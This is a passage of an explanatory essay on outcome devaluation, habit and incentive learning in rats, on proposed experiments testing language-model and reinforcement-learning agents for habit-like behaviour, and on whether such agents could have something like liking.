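Language models can face a version of the same problem in words. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4, on written puzzles based on experiments with people. In one puzzle, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds 50. The model then reads that it has been dropped into room 3 and has gone on to room 5, where the chest now holds 100 dollars. The chest in room 6 is unchanged. When the model has to choose a room from the lobby again, the right answer is room 1 instead of room 2.

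The puzzles varied in the layout of the connections and in whether they concerned rooms, people or objects. The table gives average scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect. In policy revaluation, the model also has to change a later choice to benefit from the new reward.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most rewarding path | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
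| A reward has changed | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| A connection has changed | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

GPT-4 did no worse after a reward had changed than when it only had to find the best path, so its difficulty seems to have been with planning in general rather than with updating a value. Scores varied widely between layouts (for GPT-4, the reported spread on the changed-reward puzzles was 0.40), so small differences in the table mean little. For the models other than OpenAI's, Momennejad and colleagues collected only one answer per puzzle at each setting. A successor representation would explain the low scores on policy revaluation, but so would a general weakness at finding routes.

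In larger layouts with densely connected clusters, GPT-4 sometimes listed the connections correctly but then invented others or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand the structure of the puzzles and succeeded mainly where the prompt already contained the whole route.

Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones do better on at least the simplest part of the task. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models two related facts, such as "Alice has a daughter, Beth" and "Beth has a daughter, Carol", and asked about a relationship that followed from them. The larger models, with more than about ten billion parameters, answered reliably in most of the 14 settings. This remained true when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so the models were not relying on familiar families.

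Qin and colleagues also swapped parts of the models' internal activity between prompts to find out how the models stored the facts. The models mostly stored each link separately and combined the links when a question required it. An agent that stores links this way should adapt well when one of them changes, as the model-based agent at the junction does, because it has no precomputed total to go out of date. But these puzzles had only three entities and no rewards, so this is only a prediction about revaluation.

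A model's training also affects what it stores. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, researchers trained small GPT-2 models to move around a grid. A model trained to predict the steps of random walks developed a map-like representation of the grid, while one trained on shortest paths to a goal learned a fundamentally different algorithm.

In CogEval, the models read a story about rewards instead of performing an action and earning rewards for it, as they would in a devaluation test. They also had all the information they needed in front of them when they answered, while a rat in an extinction test has to rely on what it learned in training, including any tendency to press the lever. A model that answers CogEval correctly can combine facts in a text, but the test doesn't show whether it would stop an action that thousands of rewards had taught it.

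### A devaluation experiment for a language-model agent

The closest thing to a true devaluation test for such a model is only a proposal. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) use it in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* to illustrate how a machine could help explain compulsive behaviour. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for an outcome after learning that it is worthless. This may be because their goal-directed control is weak or because their habits are too strong. The two explanations are hard to separate in patients because no existing procedure reliably creates habits in people by overtraining them.

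The experimenter would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, to respond to cues for rewards. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by stating that it has become worthless or by having it stop bringing any reward during a separate phase without mentioning the change. Each copy would then take an extinction test, in which it responds without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber derive what each explanation predicts for an agent that keeps responding.

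| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When does the agent ignore devaluation? | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Yes |
| Does it respond to devaluation once the experimenter silences the pathway from cue to response? | No | Yes |

For the last row, the experimenter switches off any part of the network that links the cue directly to the response, then repeats the test. The equivalent in rats is damaging the dorsolateral striatum, which makes heavily trained animals sensitive to devaluation again. This method works only if the agent's habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart, and in a language model they may not be separable. Schulz and Scheuber give this row the most weight because many different mechanisms can solve a task as simple as a devaluation test.

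Schulz and Scheuber cite an earlier study that gives some reason to expect goal-directed control in language-model agents. In a choice task presented as text, GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of what its actions led to. But Schulz and Scheuber present their own design as a worked example and report no results from it. Nobody else seems to have published a completed devaluation or re-exposure experiment on a language-model agent.

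The closest completed experiment is probably one of their own, described in an earlier preprint. They trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment resembles contingency degradation more than devaluation, since the researchers varied the link between action and reward but not the reward's value. It does show that a language model's history of rewards, and not just their number, can have lasting effects on how it learns.

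Long training might have other effects that look like habit. Schulz and Scheuber mention that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn after long training. A heavily trained copy might then keep responding because it had failed to learn the outcome's new worth, as DreamerV2 did. An experimenter should check that both copies learn an unrelated task equally well and test each copy many times, because identical copies can respond differently to the same input.

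### Has the agent a habit, or has it read about habits?

Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text that describes habits, overtraining, and probably devaluation experiments. It might therefore keep responding after long training because that is what usually happens in such text. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation, and regard it as the most important alternative to rule out in any language-model study of this kind. It also applies to an agent that stops, since any reader would expect a sensible person to stop working for something after learning that it is worthless.

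Their first control is to have at least two language models from other developers forecast the result before the researcher runs the experiment. The researcher shows each model what the agent will read and what the experiment will measure, and the model makes one forecast for a person and one for a language model, under several wordings. If the forecasts are right about the direction and size of an effect, the experiment cannot distinguish a real change in the agent from a continuation of familiar text. If they are wrong and the effect persists across repeated runs, something inside the agent needs explaining.

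Schulz and Scheuber had three models from other developers forecast the results of a 2025 study in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading stories about traumatic events, and less so after a relaxation exercise. The models correctly forecast the rise and the fall, including their sizes, and all three said they did not know the study. The original result is therefore what someone familiar with the literature would expect a person to report, and it gives no evidence that GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety. The forecasts missed two results. In the 2025 study, GPT-4's score also fell after a vacuum-cleaner manual, a neutral control, but this did not happen in new runs. The relaxation text also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score more than any forecast had predicted, and this result held in repeated runs.

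A forecast works when the agent's history is text that another model can read. A history of rewards is instead stored in the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the control here is a "told copy", the same model before the reward training with a description of that training in its prompt. If the told copy also ignores devaluation when its prompt describes long training, the result is no evidence that the reward training added anything. If only the trained copy ignores devaluation, the training had an effect that the description did not. The researcher must first check that the told copy can use such a description in another task, since a small model might fail to show the effect only because it can't use the description.

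An agent that passed these controls could still be playing a part, because reward training can strengthen a character that the model learned from text, such as someone who acts out of habit. To check, an experimenter could prompt a copy that had not received the reward training to play that character and see whether it behaves the same way.

The forecast may well predict the excess-habit pattern, because so much has been written about it. If it does, the behavioural rows of the table could not be evidence for excess habit, and the conclusion would have to rest on the silencing experiment. In that experiment the agent reads the same text before and after silencing, so the text cannot explain a change in its behaviour.

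Schulz and Scheuber's audit suggests that researchers rarely take such precautions. Among 43 published studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in one, none of those on models trained on text measured a forecast or ran a told copy. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none of these tests was conclusive. A language model coded the studies, and a second one from another developer classified 41 of the 43 the same way.

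### Telling an agent and letting it find out

The proposal includes two ways of lowering an outcome's worth, and they could have different effects. Experimenters can tell people that some coins now subtract points, as de Wit and colleagues did, but a rat has to learn from the food. A language-model agent can learn either way. If an experimenter tells it that an outcome is worthless, the information lasts only for that conversation, whereas further training stores the information in the agent's weights, so it carries over to new conversations.

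Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps which shows that how someone learns something can matter even when their behaviour looks the same. Some people received an electric shock after seeing a face, some watched this happen to another person, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups sweated when they saw the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to notice, the first two groups still reacted, but the people who had only been told did not.

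In the silent method, the agent should receive the devalued outcome in the separate phase without making the response that used to earn it, to match the procedure with rats. Even then, a reward of zero may teach the agent very little about the outcome, because reward training works by making highly rewarded outputs more likely. An experimenter could check what the agent learned by asking a separate copy of it what each outcome is worth.

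Adding another group would turn the design into a test of incentive learning. One copy would read that the outcome was now worthless and go straight to the test. A second would read the same statement and then receive the outcome, away from the trained response, before the test. A third would read the statement and receive a different outcome, to control for the extra experience. If all three copies could correctly report that the outcome was worthless, but only the second stopped responding, the agent would need re-exposure to the outcome, as Balleine and Dickinson's rats did.

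## Would a need for re-exposure show that an agent has something like liking?

A need for re-exposure is not enough by itself to show that an agent has something like liking. An agent has this need if it can already report that an outcome is worthless but stops working for it only after receiving it again. Dickinson and Balleine found a similar need in rats and argued that a rat learns what a food is worth from a conscious pleasant or unpleasant reaction to eating it. If the same inference held for programs, a fairly simple experiment could detect something like liking in a machine. But a program that only stores a list of outcome values can need re-exposure too.

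### The hedonic interface

A change in thirst doesn't alter a rat's lever pressing until the rat has drunk the sucrose in its new state. From this, Dickinson and Balleine infer that thirst has no direct connection to what the rat knows about the lever and the sucrose. Something must convey the body's needs to the planning system, and it seems to do so only while the animal is consuming the outcome.

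Dickinson and Balleine's "Hedonics: The Cognitive–Motivational Interface", a chapter in Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge's collection *Pleasures of the Brain*, proposes that the rat learns what the sucrose is worth through a hedonic reaction, from how pleasant it is to drink in the rat's present state. Lopez and colleagues had also suggested this. In a 1998 chapter, Dickinson and Balleine had given this role to consciousness. The planning system can't inspect the processes that regulate the body's water, but a feeling is available to it in the same way as a taste is.

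Dickinson's watermelon story illustrates how this might feel. According to the theory, the nausea he felt near the fruit made an aversion his body had already acquired available to his planning. But the story can't establish that the feeling was necessary, because the bodily process that made him gag might have changed the value of watermelon even if he had felt nothing.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin defended the evidence from rats in 2020, and considered it much more convincing than some well-known studies of pain in animals. He gave two reasons: the behaviour comes from a sophisticated system for choosing actions, and the experiments seem to contrast an unconscious evaluation with a conscious one that has similar content. Illness already disposes a rat to find sucrose disgusting, but the rat has to taste sucrose again before it has a similar evaluation that it can use to plan. In people,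 information that affects reactions but isn't available for deliberate choice is often unconscious, so the rat's evaluation might become conscious when it tastes the sucrose again.

### An anti-nausea drug during the second taste

If the reaction teaches the rat, then weakening the reaction should weaken the learning. Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague tested this in 1995 with ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug used during chemotherapy. Their rats learned two actions that earned different solutions, and illness then gave them an aversion to both solutions. The rats tasted one solution again after an injection of ondansetron and the other after an inactive injection. In an extinction test with both actions available, they more often performed the action that had earned the solution they tasted under ondansetron.

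Each rat had tasted both solutions again, so the difference can't come from the second taste merely reminding the rat of the solution. The difference depended on what happened in the rat's body during the tasting. This is better evidence for the theory than the need for re-exposure, because it identifies part of how re-exposure works. But it doesn't show that the rats felt sick, because a drug that reduced an entirely unconscious response to the solution would have had the same effect on their later choices.

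### Where the value is set

Damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, also makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. Balleine and colleagues found this whether or not the outcome was present in the test, in a series of studies described in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*. According to *The drive to strive*, monkeys with amygdala damage have a similar, lasting problem. After eating their fill of one food, they are worse than other monkeys at choosing the object that covers the other food.

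Permanent damage can't show which step has gone wrong. An animal without a working amygdala might react normally to the food but fail to store its value, or it might store the value but be unable to use it. Wassum, Ostlund, Balleine and colleagues (2009) separated these steps with a temporary intervention in *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events*.

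Wassum and colleagues trained rats that had gone only two hours without food on a two-lever sequence for sucrose, like the one Baltz and colleagues later used with mice. Some of the rats then went 23 hours without food. Just before giving the rats 30 free deliveries of sucrose, they infused either an inactive liquid or naloxone, which blocks the receptors for the brain's own opioids, into one small region of each rat's brain. A sensor recorded how fast the rats licked, which they used as a measure of how palatable the sucrose was. The next day, with no drug, the rats could press the levers for four minutes without earning sucrose.

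Among rats given the inactive liquid, hungrier ones licked faster and later pressed the first lever more. Naloxone removed one effect or the other, depending on which brain region received it.

| Region that received naloxone | Did hunger raise licking rate? | Did hunger raise later pressing? |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens shell (16 rats) | No | Yes |
| Ventral pallidum (18 rats) | No | Yes |
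| Basolateral amygdala (26 rats, then 26 more) | Yes | No |

The evidence is uneven. Naloxone significantly changed the effect of hunger on licking in the nucleus accumbens (p = 0.009) but not in the ventral pallidum (p = 0.09). A Bayesian analysis favoured no rise in licking under naloxone by only about 2 to 1 in the accumbens and 3 to 1 in the pallidum. In the amygdala, it favoured no rise in pressing by about 4 to 1. But naloxone in the accumbens or pallidum gave no sign of preventing the later rise in pressing, and the rats that had received it in the pallidum pressed somewhat more.

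These results are hard to explain with a simple version of the hedonic theory. If a rat learns what sucrose is worth from how much it likes the taste, rats that showed no extra liking while hungry should not have raised the value of sucrose, but they did. Rats with naloxone in the amygdala showed the extra liking but failed to learn from it. Wassum and colleagues suggest that a third system, perhaps in the circuits that link the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends signals about a food both to the regions that control palatability and to the amygdala. The rat would then still learn from a reaction to food, but the licking, and perhaps the face and mouth movements that researchers use to measure liking, would be a separate effect of that reaction.

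### Storing a value and using it

Wassum and colleagues also gave naloxone or the inactive liquid a second time, just before the test. Naloxone in the amygdala at that point made no difference. Rats that had learned the higher value of sucrose still acted on it, and rats given naloxone both times still showed no learning, so the first dose had not left them with a memory they could recall only under the drug. Opioid activity in the amygdala therefore seems necessary for setting the value of sucrose but not for using it afterwards. A rat at the lever doesn't seem to need a fresh reaction to sucrose to know what it is worth, which counts against the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's proposal that people and animals recall the value of something by partly re-creating the emotion it first produced.

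In another experiment, the rats were hungry throughout. With naloxone in the amygdala, they pressed normally for four minutes while no sucrose was available. When pressing earned sucrose again, they pressed for about 12 minutes and earned an average of 24 rewards before slowing below their own drug-free performance. Naloxone in the nucleus accumbens shell, the ventral pallidum or the neighbouring central part of the amygdala had no such effect.

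If naloxone had only stopped the rats from changing the stored value, their pressing should have stayed the same, because the old value was high. The gradual fall in pressing suggests that they were still learning, and that each drink counted for less than it should have for a hungry rat. This would also explain why naloxone didn't lower pressing in the rats that had gone only two hours without food, since hunger had added little to the drink's value for them. This is only one interpretation of the two results, but the distinction matters for testing machines, because blocking a signal and blocking the storage of its effects may give different results.

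### The learning does not seem to need dopamine

Reinforcement-learning models of the brain usually connect learning from reward with dopamine, whose release often resembles a reward prediction error. A rat might therefore need dopamine to learn a food's new worth. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) tested this with flupenthixol, a drug that blocks two main types of dopamine receptor.

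The experimenters first confirmed that their dose of flupenthixol worked. In 16 rats, a sound that had signalled sucrose increased both lever pressing and visits to the place where sucrose arrived. After flupenthixol, the sound increased neither. They then gave the same dose to 16 other rats before free sucrose, and an inactive injection to 16 more. Each of these 32 rats received the sucrose once after 3 hours without food and once after 23.

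Without the drug, rats visited the delivery place more often when hungry, and flupenthixol abolished this increase. The drugged rats still licked faster when hungry, as the others did. In a test without the drug the next day, they also pressed more for sucrose after having tasted it while hungry. Bayesian comparisons favoured no effect of the drug on licking or later pressing by between 3.4 and 3.9 to 1. Flupenthixol therefore reduced wanting, in the sense of the pull of reward cues, but did not detectably reduce liking or incentive learning. An earlier study by Dickinson and colleagues, which gave rats several rounds of drug and re-exposure, had reached a similar conclusion about learning.

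Wassum and colleagues note that they tested the rats soon after the injection, so the drug may not have reached its full effect, and that licking may be less sensitive to it. *D1- and D2-like receptors differentially mediate the effects of dopaminergic transmission* reports a similar result in monkeys, though it tested only two. Blocking dopamine receptors weakened the effect of an expected reward on the monkeys' behaviour but not their preference for sucrose.

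So an artificial agent's prediction error isn't the counterpart of liking merely because it resembles dopamine. In the junction problem, a Q-learning agent computes a prediction error whenever it eats a pellet, but it stores no value for the pellet as an outcome that it could use to choose at the junction. The rats' incentive learning required a signal that changed such a value, and dopamine doesn't seem to have been that signal.

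### Can a liking reaction go unfelt?

Kent Berridge, who with Terry Robinson established much of the distinction between wanting and liking, does not think liking has to be conscious. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) look for it in the facial reactions to sweet and bitter tastes that rats and mice share with monkeys, apes and newborn babies. Injecting an opioid drug into a region of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens doubles or triples its positive reactions to sucrose. In nearly all other parts of the nucleus accumbens, the same drug makes the rat eat more but doesn't increase its positive reactions.

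None of this tells us whether the rat feels pleasure, and Berridge and colleagues argue that people can have such reactions without feeling pleasure. Their examples are reactions to a happy face shown too briefly to see and to a very low dose of cocaine. The philosopher Pober describes two experiments with faces in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*. In one, thirsty people who had unknowingly seen happy faces poured themselves more of a fruit drink than a control group did, and those who had seen angry faces poured less. In the other, people took a single sip, and those who had seen happy faces rated the drink as tastier and worth more money. Neither group reported any change in mood.

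These experiments show that a cause people didn't notice can change how they value a drink without changing the mood they report. But the people in the second experiment were aware of the drink and said it tasted better. Dickinson and Balleine could reply that the faces changed the conscious pleasure of tasting the drink. To show that an unfelt reaction can set the value of an outcome, an experimenter would have to find people who learn to work for a drink while rating its taste the same as before.

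Pober also makes a broader argument against another philosopher, Walter Veit. Veit holds that feelings first evolved more than 500 million years ago, when animals began to move about and had to weigh food against danger and cold. They needed a common currency, a single scale for comparing unlike things, and Veit thinks that feeling good or bad supplied it. Pober accepts the need but thinks that other processes could have met it earlier. He thinks unconscious affect, a reaction that serves the same function as a feeling but is not felt, would have been enough and would have used fewer resources. He also argues that a feeling exists only while the animal has it, so an animal that chooses by past experience must store values somewhere else. A learning system can store and correct these values without awareness, and an animal with such a system would already have a common currency.

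His point about the resources consciousness needs assumes that consciousness is something added to the evaluation. If such an evaluation is always conscious when a brain carries it out, evolution would have had no unconscious version that needed fewer resources to select. His point about storage is harder to answer. Dickinson and Balleine also separate the momentary reaction from the value that the rat stores, so both sides can agree that the stored value isn't a feeling. They disagree about whether a feeling has to produce it, and a need for re-exposure doesn't help decide that.

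### The lookup-table objection

Suppose an office program orders paper from the supplier with the lowest price in a table, which lists the price on each supplier's latest invoice. The cheapest supplier doubles its price, but the program would still order from it because the table has the old price. A manager then buys a box from that supplier by phone, and the invoice updates the table. The program places its next order with a different supplier, although none of its own orders was charged the higher price.

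The program needed re-exposure because it stores a worth for each outcome and changes that worth only when the outcome is delivered. This doesn't show that it dislikes expensive paper. The junction planner with one learned number per food works the same way, so its need for re-exposure doesn't show that it likes or dislikes a food.

The comparison of agents at the junction suggested that an agent that stops working for a devalued outcome only after re-exposure has a learned value attached to the outcome, separate from the action that earns it. But a table can store such a value, and the process that puts it there may involve nothing like a reaction to the outcome.

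The objection also applies to rats, whose need for re-exposure would not by itself show that they like or dislike anything. The case for liking in rats also rests on the ondansetron experiment, the faces they make, and the similarity between their brains and those of people, who can report what they feel.

A program can also reproduce the contrast that Butlin emphasised in 2020. The rule that assigns rewards at the junction already makes the pellet worth 0 to a sated agent, but the agent's planning keeps using 10 until it eats one. The evaluation then becomes available to planning, but there is no reason to think that it has become conscious. The contrast may be better evidence in an animal, whose planning system resembles one that supports consciousness in people.

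### What else an evaluation would have to do

In the slides of a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin has since proposed conditions for a state to count as a valenced experience, meaning one that feels good or bad. The state has to pick out something that is happening or that the agent imagines, such as a taste or an action. It must also motivate the agent to pursue or avoid that thing, possibly by causing it to learn. He adds, with a question mark, that it should feed into further thinking instead of producing an action directly. It also has to be conscious, which he treats as a separate question.

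Butlin applies these conditions to several kinds of program. When a simple network learns from rewards, each reward arrives after the network has processed its input and only changes its weights. The reward can't affect how the network processes that input, so the network has no experience that evaluates the input. A transformer trained by algorithm distillation, a method in which a network learns to improve from a record of its own attempts, does better on this condition because it can connect an earlier reward with what it did and act differently. So does the part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that rates possible future positions and so influences its choice of move. The action values of a Q-learning network seem to him more like feelings of motivation, because they result from an evaluation and are not an input to one.

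These conditions don't exclude the lookup-table planner. When it eats a pellet while sated, the reward signal concerns a particular outcome. The signal doesn't directly produce any action, but it causes learning that later leads the agent to avoid that outcome. It therefore meets most of the functional conditions, although one might doubt that the agent itself is evaluating anything if the reward is computed outside it. Butlin concludes that many representations in AI systems are candidates for valenced experience, and that a theory needs to say more about how such a state must affect behaviour. He rejects the idea that only living things with real interests can qualify, noting that animals also have good and bad experiences connected with events outside their own bodies, such as reproduction.

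A better test should therefore check whether the agent itself evaluates the outcome while consuming it. It should also check whether that evaluation depends on the agent's state and causes the change in the outcome's stored worth.

### A test with four conditions

An experimenter could change a trained agent's motivational state and then treat four copies of the agent differently. The first copy would go straight to the test. The second would consume the outcome in the new state, with the action unavailable. The third would do the same while the experimenter silenced the internal signal that arises during consumption. The fourth would receive only information about the outcome's new worth. All four would then choose without any chance to learn during the test.

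Suppose that a planner in the junction problem stores one number per food and computes its own reaction to each pellet as 10 times its hunger. It trains with hunger at 1, so its stored worth for a pellet is 10. The experimenter then sets hunger to 0 and gives some copies of the planner one pellet, which they learn from at a rate of 0.5. Going right for sucrose is worth 5.4 throughout.

| Treatment | Signal while eating | Stored worth afterwards | Value of left | First choice |
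|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-exposure | None | 10 | 9 | Left |
| Re-exposure | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | Right |
| Re-exposure, signal held at 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | Left |
| Told that the pellet is now worth 0 | None | 0 | 0 | Right |

The way the experimenter silences the signal affects the result. A sated agent would compute a signal of 0, so if the experimenter set it to 0, the copy would lower its stored worth to 5 and go right, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the signal was unnecessary. Holding the signal at its level from training is closer to what ondansetron probably did to the rats, which was to remove the change in their reaction but leave the taste. The experimenter could also let the signal vary and prevent the agent from updating the stored worth. The agent would then go left, as it would with the signal held constant, but for a different reason, so an experimenter who wants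 to study the reaction should not block the update.

The third treatment makes sense only if the signal arises inside the agent. In many reinforcement-learning programs, the environment computes the reward and sends it to the agent as a number. Holding that number at 10 would only give the agent false information about the pellet, and the result would not be evidence about the agent's reaction to it. A fair test would give the agent the pellet's properties and its own energy level, and let it compute the signal from them.

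In a trained network, the experimenter has to find the signal first. A candidate would be activity that differs between eating a pellet while hungry and eating it while sated, and that predicts how much the agent's later choices change. As a control, the experimenter should alter unrelated activity by the same amount, since a large enough disturbance anywhere might stop the agent from learning. The copy with the signal silenced should still recognise the pellet, eat it and remember eating it.

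Different patterns of choices across the four copies would support different conclusions. In the table, "works" means that the copy keeps choosing the devalued outcome.

| No re-exposure | Re-exposure | Signal silenced | Told | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | The agent can work out the new worth in advance |
| Works | Works | Works | Works | A habit, stored action values or a failure to learn |
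| Works | Works | Works | Stops | The agent can use a statement but did not learn enough from consuming |
| Works | Stops | Stops | Either | Consuming matters, but not through the silenced signal |
| Works | Stops | Works | Stops | The signal changes the stored worth, and so can a statement |
| Works | Stops | Works | Works | The agent learns the new worth from the signal and cannot get it from the statement |

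The last pattern is closest to what the hedonic theory would predict for an animal that can't get a new value from its bodily state in any other way. But the paper-ordering program would also ignore a statement, because it can't read one, so the fourth treatment is informative only if the agent uses statements in its other choices and can report that the outcome is now worthless. A language-model agent might also show the last pattern because it had read about rats that need to taste their food again. Silencing helps test this explanation, because the second and third copies read the same text.

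If a copy stops after a statement, liking may still play a part in setting values. A person who hears that the milk is sour will leave it in the fridge without tasting it, because they have already tasted sour milk and the statement tells them which known value applies. To test whether a statement can supply a value the agent has never learned, the experimenter has to describe an outcome or a bodily state that is new to it. The experimenter could tell the junction agent either that pellets now bring 0 points or only that it is no longer hungry. The second statement would help only an agent that already knew how hunger affects the worth of pellets.

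### From a teaching signal to a reaction

The last pattern would show that the agent has a signal that sets how much outcomes are worth. This signal is more like the process that naloxone blocks in the rat's basolateral amygdala than the liking that researchers infer from rats' licking and facial movements. Calling it liking-like would require evidence that it also affects how the agent behaves while consuming the outcome.

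The experimenter can test whether an agent's reaction to food influences its present behaviour by turning off all learning and letting it eat a pellet in ten bites, with the option of leaving after each one. A planner whose reward signal only updates a stored number would take all ten bites whether hungry or sated, because that number would still be 10. An agent whose reaction also influences its present behaviour might leave after two when sated. Holding the reward signal at its hungry level should then make the sated agent take all ten bites. If it still left after two, its low hunger would be affecting its eating through something other than the reward signal.

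In the reverse intervention, the experimenter keeps the agent hungry, forces the signal to 0 while the agent eats one pellet away from the junction, and then stops interfering. With the same learning rate, the stored worth falls to 5 and the agent goes right, although a pellet is still worth 10 to it. This would show that changing the signal is enough to change the agent's choice, even when the pellet and the agent's needs stay the same. Silencing the signal during the test as well would show whether the agent needs it only for learning, as the rats seemed to need opioids in the amygdala.

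An agent that met all these conditions would have an internal evaluation that depends on its state, affects consumption and teaches it what to work for later. It would be reasonable to call this something like liking in Berridge's sense, where liking need not be felt. But a programmer could write such an agent in a few dozen lines, and very few people would accept that the program was conscious. If meeting these conditions isn't enough for consciousness, then Dickinson and Balleine's claim about rats depends on facts about the rat's brain that the experimenter hasn't reproduced in the agent. Butlin's decision to judge consciousness separately seems right for this reason.

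### If an agent does not need re-exposure

If an agent stops working for an outcome before consuming it again, that is not evidence that it lacks liking. Robinson and Berridge's rats wanted salt before they had tasted it in their new state, and most of them still showed signs of liking it. Balleine and colleagues' rats needed re-exposure to change the first action of a sequence but not the last. If the test showed whether an animal has hedonic reactions, these rats would have them for one action and lack them for the other, which nobody would claim.

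A planner that reads its reward function might still have a consumption-time signal with all the effects just described, but not depend on it for choosing. Similarly, some training while half-hungry removed the need for re-exposure in the planner with weights for hunger, but the only change in its response to eating a pellet was how much it had left to learn.

If an agent doesn't need re-exposure, the experimenter can still measure how its state affects consumption and whether silencing the signal changes that effect. The experimenter can also introduce an outcome unlike anything the agent has consumed before, so that it has no learned worth to rely on. If the agent can calculate the worth of even a completely new outcome from a description, its choices before consuming the outcome won't depend on a liking-like reaction, so the experimenter should look for one in what happens inside the agent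 during consumption.
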